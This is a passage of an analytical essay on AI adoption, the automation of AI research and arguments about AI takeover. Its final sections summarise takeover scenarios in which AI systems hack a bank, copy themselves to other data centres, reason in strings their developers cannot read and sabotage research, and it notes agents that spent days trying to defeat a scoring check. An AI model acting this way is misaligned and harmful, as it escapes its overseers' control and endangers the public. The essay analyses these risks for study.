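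People can adopt a technology quickly but use it very little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts many of these points but objects that the essay uses them to understate AI's impact. Electricity may also be a poor guide to how fast AI will be adopted. Factories had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas most offices already have the computers they need to use AI. AI could help companies adopt it by writing the software that connects it to their records or by training their staff.

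The bottleneck formula also applies to adoption. Suppose 80 per cent of the delay comes from work that AI could do almost instantly, and the rest from approvals, construction and negotiation. Adoption would be at most five times faster, so the forty years that electricity took would shrink to eight at best. That would be very fast for an economy, but a new model would still not change everything in a few months.

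A new company built entirely around AI may not have to wait for old ones to reorganise. It can take customers from competitors before they finish changing their habits, but it would still need licences, suppliers and customers who trust it.

Slow adoption also doesn't protect against misuse. A hacker could use a model against a hospital tomorrow, even if the hospital might take ten years to let the same model treat patients. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan say he agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about dangerous uses. They concede that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but they think society can prepare by strengthening its defences.

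### The economy in late 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Korinek and colleagues give a figure of 18 per cent for late 2025. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. A business counts as a user whether it relies on AI for everything or for an occasional email, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does.

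AI's effects on the wider economy have so far been hard to see. US output per hour grew 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies said that AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before.

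We should not expect AI to have much visible effect on productivity figures yet. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 per cent of tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, which comes to 1.4 per cent of the economy's work. With their range of savings, this would have raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent in total since 2024, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide.

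AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But growth has not been steady. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put OpenAI's rate at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier.

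Revenue shows that many people find AI worth buying, but it is a poor measure of how much of the economy AI has automated. Revenue of $100 billion equals 0.2 per cent of the $50 trillion that the world's workers earn. If AI did work for a tenth of what people would charge, that revenue could represent work worth 2 per cent of those earnings. But some customers are paying for experiments that replace no work.

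These figures are consistent with Acemoglu's estimate, but also with the early stages of a much larger effect. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues differ by only a few tenths of a per cent of GDP until mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. We therefore can't tell which scenario we are in from the fact that growth looks normal today.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has automated driving, which people once thought far too difficult for computers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

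Even so, California has barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit six days later. The department cited repeated incidents of this kind and called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

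Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every state, though the order covered only California. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Safety problems had already stopped its freeway rides in California once that year. The cars still run on city streets.

Cars can have a low crash rate and still pose a real hazard in rare situations, because the crash rate is an average over every kind of driving. Suppose they meet a confusing construction site once every 100,000 miles, or about 2,700 times in 270 million miles. If they drove into a closed lane each time without hurting anyone, the injury figures would not change. A regulator concerned about construction workers can reasonably give these cases more weight than the average does.

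Automation also makes mistakes more uniform. Human drivers misread road signs in different ways, but Waymo's cars run software from the same company, so a weakness in one is likely to be shared by many. The state's response is also more uniform, because a change to Waymo's permit affects every car it has in California, whereas suspending one careless taxi driver doesn't affect the others.

Driving is also only part of a taxi driver's job, and someone still has to clean, charge and repair the cars. To take over the whole sector, Waymo would need far more vehicles and depots, and permission to drive wherever passengers want to go. If a trip to the airport takes 25 minutes by freeway and 50 on city streets, a ban on freeway driving halves the number of such trips a car can make, however well it drives.

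Driverless cars give some support to both sides of the argument about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this kind of automation takes decades and that safety concerns can halt it at any point. But regulators let the cars onto city streets, and many passengers now use them.

### What OmegaStar and GPT-7 would need besides skill

Outside Kokotajlo's story, the first problem with GPT-7 would be the cost of running it. A network with 10^17 parameters needs about 2 x 10^17 FLOP for each token, so a copy that writes ten tokens a second needs 2 x 10^18 FLOP per second. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so one copy would need about 2,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, this digital worker would cost about $4,000 an hour. On the Compute Fairy's computers, the cost would be negligible. OmegaStar would be cheaper to run than GPT-7 because it has far fewer parameters.

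The systems would also have to learn how each customer works. GPT-7's training data would contain more text than any person has read, but it wouldn't include which supplier a particular factory manager trusts, or why. OmegaStar could get this information from the manager, and a GPT-7 bureaucracy could keep notes on what it learned. The company would have to give either system access to its records and accounts, and someone would have to take responsibility for the system's mistakes.

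A very capable system could use its skill to help with many of these needs, for example by writing its own connecting software, designing robots and making a persuasive case to customers. It would still need someone else to grant it a driving permit, and someone would have to build the factories before the robots could be made.

But a system with no body could still have an enormous effect. In the classification that Korinek and colleagues use, 62 per cent of American workers have cognitive jobs. If GPT-7 could supply an almost unlimited amount of that work but none of the rest, the effect would depend on whether people changed jobs. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two kinds of work, and leaving aside buildings and machines, the total amount of work would rise to at most 2.7 times today's level if nobody changed jobs, and about seven times if everyone moved to the remaining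 work. Even the lower figure is equivalent to about fifty years of growth at 2 per cent a year. Kokotajlo's claim about a significant fraction of the economy could therefore hold without robots, provided that millions of employers handed over the work.

The lab that built the system would be the easiest employer to convince to use it, because it already has the computers and the records and needs nobody's permission to let an AI do its research.

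## Automating AI research

AI research differs from other work that AI might take over. Reviewing contracts doesn't make an AI better at reviewing them, but doing AI research can produce a better AI, which then does the next round of research. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, and it has already begun in a small way. A Google DeepMind agent called AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the time needed to train language models by 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

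Kokotajlo expected OmegaStar and GPT-7 to speed up AI research greatly. One very capable system could then help build a better one, which could help build the next. But even with this feedback, progress can slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

### Which steps of research AI does

AI researchers choose a question, write code, run experiments and judge the results. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at some labs and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose most of the questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed account from inside a lab, with figures from the company's own records and staff.

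In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google has said that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code and that engineers approve it, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI.

To test how well Claude runs experiments, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Tasks like this suit AI best because the goal is fixed and a computer can measure the result.

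Judging results is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. The best model of November 2025 scored 51 per cent. These figures overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

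Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. When Epoch AI tried models on its own research tasks, they reused old ideas and missed the most important findings, which also suggests that models are still weak at choosing what to work on and judging results.

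### The condition for acceleration

Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when a lab can get the same capability from half the computing. Let E be research effort. A simple model of progress is:

growth rate of A = E^a × A^(-b)

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. With a = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly discoveries get harder. With b = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if effort stays the same.

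As long as people do the research, a lab has to keep hiring to keep up its pace. If AI does all of it, a doubling of A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. We can then replace E with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a - b). Growth speeds up if a is greater than b, and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(b - a) times as long as the last:

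| | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | If the first takes 6 months, the eleventh takes |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | 93% | 3 months |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.5 | 107% | 12 months |

In the first case, the model implies infinitely many doublings in about seven and a half years. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of computers can do, and *a* would fall or *b* would rise as software approached that limit. The second case still gives about ten doublings in the same period, or about a thousandfold improvement.

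Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Past data can tell us something about the ratio a/b. When A grows at a steady rate, the help from rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of discoveries, so a/b equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. In other words, it is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. A ratio above 1 means acceleration once AI does all the research. Forethought, a research organisation, collected these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

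| Field | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
| Logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year divided by the 7 per cent annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Even for image recognition, which Forethought considers more relevant, the range includes values above and below 1.

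Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, partly because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities. If the amount of hardware stays fixed, it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, so the evidence doesn't settle even whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Much of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Language models have improved faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, doubling about every four and a half months.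 Other recent estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year.

Researchers usually estimate the rate of algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement in AI and subtracting the part explained by extra computing. An error in estimating computing's contribution therefore causes an opposite error in estimating that of algorithms. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have typically been too high. If so, outsiders have underestimated how much algorithms contributed to those models' performance.

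Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the ratio at about 1, because they estimate that efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments each roughly tripled every year. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year while effort tripled, the ratio would be 1.6.

They also work out what acceleration would require today, when AI does only part of the research and effort does not yet rise in proportion to A. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which software that is 2.7 times as efficient scores about 6.5 points higher. With a ratio of 1, a 6.5-point gain would also have to multiply research effort by 2.7, or increase it by roughly 15 per cent for each point.

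To see how close we are to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If they are right, and AI added nothing at the start of that period, each point raised productivity by 9 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have required a ninefold gain. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

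Their conclusion is sensitive to the ratio. If the ratio is 1.6, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to a little over 9 per cent, almost exactly their estimate of the current level. However, they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4 per cent per point.

### Experiments need computers

The main objection to a software-driven acceleration is that testing ideas takes computing power. A lab with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before might produce a million proposals and be unable to test most of them promptly. Whether this would stop the acceleration depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution described in the previous section.

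Whitfill and Wu find that the condition for accelerating growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. If the elasticity is above 1, a must still exceed b. If it is exactly 1, a times labour's share of research effort must exceed b. With a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and labour providing half of the effort, the product is 0.3, so the accelerating case in the table above becomes a slowing one. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of computing eventually caps research effort, and growth speeds up only if discoveries get easier over time. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that they do, because human research alone would then have accelerated without limit.

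The elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers measures how easily a lab can replace one with the other. If a lab can do this easily, it will buy much more computing when computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers. One estimate based on this reasoning used 27 yearly observations of the choices made by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It put the elasticity at 2.58, which would make computing a weak limit on automated AI research.

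A second estimate assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models, because small ones don't reveal what will work at full scale. The price of these full-sized experiments has risen faster than wages. Labs nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimated elasticity was -0.10, which could not be distinguished from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

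We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of what each lab spent on training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in that year, in which 90 per cent of research computing went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

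Kokotajlo's story illustrates the difference between the two models. A budget of 10^35 FLOP would be enough for about 300 billion training runs the size of GPT-3's, but only one the size of GPT-7's. If small experiments are informative enough, GPT-7 could run an almost unlimited number of them. If only full-sized experiments are informative enough, hundreds of millions of copies of GPT-7 would be waiting for the result of a single one.

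Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI research can make substantial progress with small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it once the answer was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts. But some of the most valuable algorithms, such as mixture of experts, help mainly in large networks. A lab with fixed hardware would lack the increasingly large computers that past researchers used to look for such methods.

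Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Forethought replies that a lab could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the lab could train the next model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time.

People would also limit research for as long as they did some of the work, as in the wider economy. If AI did half of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, even unlimited computing power would raise research capacity at most fourfold, according to a formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

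### Measured effects on programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 tasks in projects the programmers had known for an average of five years, and decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

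In February, METR (2026) described a follow-up study of 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time taken by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who had been in the first study, and by 4 per cent for the newcomers. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the ranges of uncertainty run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning programmers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the newcomers.

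METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on half of someone's tasks and 90 per cent on the rest, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. If the person submits only tasks from the first half, the study will measure a 10 per cent saving, although the average across all the tasks is 50 per cent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

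AI labs report much larger effects, but with weaker methods. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true effect was somewhat lower. In the 2025 trial, programmers overestimated their speed with AI by about half. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the true gain would be less than threefold.

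OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. The increase shows that OpenAI found the agents worth running on computers it could have used for experiments, but it doesn't show how much research they produced.

More code can also mean more work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* cites records of 22,000 programmers showing that individuals got more done with AI, but code review time and the number of bugs grew several times faster than output. Some of the code may also be work that nobody would have paid for before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that its supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes usefully made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic had previously tolerated those errors.

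### Is progress itself speeding up?

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

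The central estimate is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the scores, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Because the period is so short, the choice of starting point greatly affects the result. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's own figures from the spring give a speed-up of 1.86 times if the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it begins with its successor, Opus 4.6.

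METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But outsiders can't check the 80 per cent estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which it said could help competitors. Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Claude was writing hardly any of Anthropic's code at the time.

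Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling the rate of progress is more impressive than it sounds, since AI speeds up only the research work and the returns to extra work diminish. In the model above, doubling the growth rate of A takes 3.2 times as much effort if a is 0.6, and 5.7 times as much if a is 0.4. Likewise, if greater researcher productivity really quadrupled effort, software would improve only 2.3 times as fast if a is 0.6, and 1.7 times as fast if a is 0.4.

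### Early signs

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining acceleration would be that each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last while a lab's staff and computers stayed the same. No leading lab holds these constant, so outsiders would need to know how fast each is growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. They also suggest an easy way to study how much computing limits progress: ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

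Labs have begun to release some information about AI's role in their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Outsiders can learn a little from public code. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced programmer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced changes that the models estimated would take such a programmer more than 24 hours.

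A warning based on a threshold may come late if nobody can measure the speed-up precisely. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

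A short acceleration could also end on its own. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses only 50 per cent of a chip's capacity. AI might fix that within weeks, and progress would look very fast, but the gain can never exceed a factor of two. It would be more significant if AI kept finding better neural network designs, where past gains have been much larger and each idea takes more resources to test.

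Acceleration may be more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Models might then quickly get better at making training cheaper, but improve much more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic suspects that models may eventually acquire this judgement too, as they did the ability to explain jokes. If they don't, people will still have to choose the questions, and a lab could have far more experiments than its staff have time to think about.

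## What a concrete story shows, and what the lack of one shows

Kokotajlo's reader could not tell a story in which OmegaStar took control of a lab. Some people treat the lack of such a story as evidence that a takeover won't happen. Others think it shows nothing, because a system much cleverer than people would find a way that people can't see.

The sceptical argument has two premises:

1. People have looked for a convincing account of how an AI system would take over, and have not found one.
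2. If a takeover were likely, they would have found one by now.

How much we can learn from failing to find a concrete story depends on how good the search was. Suppose a workable route to takeover is initially as likely to exist as not. If one exists, the searchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding a convincing account of it. If none exists, they still have a 20 per cent chance of producing a convincing but mistaken account. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that a route exists from 50 to 11 per cent. But if the searchers had only a 30 per cent chance of finding a real route, finding nothing would lower the chance that one exists to just 47 per cent.

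How much a failed search shows also depends on how well the searcher knows the subject. Steckler's failure to find a quick route to the US arsenal is some evidence that none exists, because he had been responsible for part of that arsenal. Failing to imagine what an unfamiliar machine could do is much weaker evidence of its limits. Kokotajlo guessed that AI experts in 2010, given a description of GPT-7, would have said that it probably couldn't even write grammatical English. Nobody tested this, but his guess is easy to believe because the experts would not have known how much language models improve with size.

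The opposite argument, that a smarter system would find a way, needs three premises:

1. The system is much better than people at finding ways to reach its goals.
2. Taking over would serve those goals.
3. At least one way of taking over is open to it.

People who make this argument often give only the first premise. But intelligence doesn't help when there is no way to reach the goal. No player, however clever, can force a win at noughts and crosses against someone who plays correctly. If "it would find a way" were a sufficient argument, it would also show that the system could send messages faster than light.

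### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more careful version of this argument, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge tried to write a story about a mind greater than any human's, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

*Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves that would lead to it.

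Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your prediction for the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You would also think a strange move was probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but probably good for some reason you had missed if Deep Blue did.

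People's inability to describe OmegaStar's moves is therefore a poor reason to expect it to fail. But we are confident about Deep Blue because of several facts about chess that have no equivalent for OmegaStar:

| | Deep Blue | OmegaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Everyone knows which moves are legal | Nobody knows all the actions that would be open to it |
| Goal | Its programmers built it to win | Its training could produce several different goals |
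| Starting position | Both sides have the same pieces | People have the power stations, the police and the armies |
| Record | Many past games | No past attempts by a similar system |

Chess players can use the results of past games to predict how a difference in strength will affect future ones. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Nobody has a rating for OmegaStar or for a government, so "much more intelligent" can't be converted into a chance of winning.

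The starting position matters because skill can overcome only a limited handicap. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will still beat a beginner, but will usually lose to another grandmaster. We don't know how large a handicap superior intelligence could overcome in a contest with a state.

We could understand some of what an AI system was doing without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could work out that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. In the same way, we could recognise that a system was gathering computing power and hiding its activity before we knew why. This works only if the system has a goal that more power would help it reach.

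The difference in rules also suggests that people can make a system more predictable by restricting what it can do. In Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A system that can only answer multiple-choice questions has few possible actions, but nobody can list everything it might do if it gets an internet connection.

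The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reason not to rely too much on either argument. OpenAI had no story of how its agents would communicate, and they communicated anyway. But an observer who knew only that the agents were skilled and were trying to get full marks would have predicted that they would submit the flags they had found. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't using. The same kind of prediction works for Deep Blue partly because it always identifies checkmate correctly, while these agents misjudged what would get them full marks.

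### Long chains and many routes

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which 142 students read about an imaginary woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. The students had to choose which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85 per cent of them, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

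Professional forecasters also made the mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. At a 1982 conference, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The typical answers were 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

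A takeover story can mislead readers who find every step plausible into thinking that the ending is likely. If the story has seven steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 21 per cent chance of happening (0.8^7).

A concrete story describes only one way a takeover could happen. If an AI system had ten independent routes to power, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40 per cent (1 - 0.95^10). The overall chance of a takeover can therefore be substantial even if each individual story is improbable.

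The weak point is the word "independent". Suppose all ten routes require the system to stay hidden from its developers. Each route can still have a 5 per cent chance overall, but the total depends on how likely the system is to stay hidden:

| Chance of staying hidden | Chance that each route works if it does | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
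| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

In the last row, the ten routes either all succeed or all fail, so having ten is no better than having one. Most real proposals are somewhere in between. Hijacking drones and bribing officials are different plans, but both need a system that seeks power, has enough computers and goes unnoticed for long enough. Adding another plan with the same needs raises the total much less than the 40 per cent figure implies.

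### Carlsmith's six premises

In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build APS systems at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
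| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

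In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The individual numbers help to show where people disagree. Someone who thinks safe systems will be fairly easy to build will object to the 40 per cent in the third row, while Steckler's doubts mostly concern the 40 per cent in the fifth. New evidence about a premise can also change the total, so anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled would get about 10 per cent from the other four.

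Critics object that long chains of premises tend to produce estimates that are too low, a problem Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages that Trump would have to survive, each with a 50 per cent chance. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the last two should be higher than 50 per cent. Trump won the nomination, although one result can't show that the estimate was wrong.

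People also hesitate to give a premise a probability as high as 98 per cent, and small amounts of caution compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities should be higher by a tenth of its value, the result would be 8.3 per cent instead of 5.1. The calculation also leaves out any catastrophe that happens when one of the premises is false.

But the same method can make safety look unlikely. Suppose people will keep control only if they train their systems well, notice failures, agree on what to do and act in time. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of going right, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent. Dividing either outcome into steps tends to make it look improbable. A sensible check is to do this for both outcomes and see whether the two probabilities add up to about 100 per cent.

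### What people learn by writing a story

A detailed forecast can be useful even if the detail makes it less likely to be right. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is sure to get many things wrong, and that he sees stories as an addition to ordinary forecasts with dates and probabilities. Writing out each step can show that an idea that sounded crazy makes sense, or that a sensible-sounding one has plot holes nobody can fix. It can also raise questions nobody had thought to ask. Kokotajlo first wondered what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings when his story reached the point where millions of people were asking them.

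A story can also show which steps matter most. In one scenario, a company trains a very large language model to maximise the profits of a real business. The model makes more money by hacking a small bank than by anything else it has tried, and training reinforces this behaviour. It then breaks into another company's data centre and starts a copy of itself. The developers notice about twenty hours after the first hack and take another eight to persuade the US government to shut down the second data centre. By then copies are running in China, Iran and Europe, and the other governments don't trust the American request to switch them off.

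Writing the story led the author to believe that a system of roughly human ability would have to copy itself to another data centre in almost any takeover, so protecting a model's weights from the model itself could be very valuable. The author also saw more clearly how an AI system could exploit the rivalry between the United States and China. A reader replied that the copying might no longer be necessary, since an agent can run on an ordinary server and send its requests to commercial models. The reader could challenge this specific step because the story had spelled it out.

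Josh Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) is a darker and much more detailed story. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls it his "worst nightmare" and says it is not a prediction, because he does not expect progress to be so fast or so hard to control. In the story, a model called U3 learns to reason in strings of numbers that its developers can't read. It takes over the company's computers, sabotages research that might expose it, and lets foreign spies steal a copy of it. It then uses a faked military order to provoke a war between the United States and China, releases engineered diseases, and builds its own industry with human recruits.

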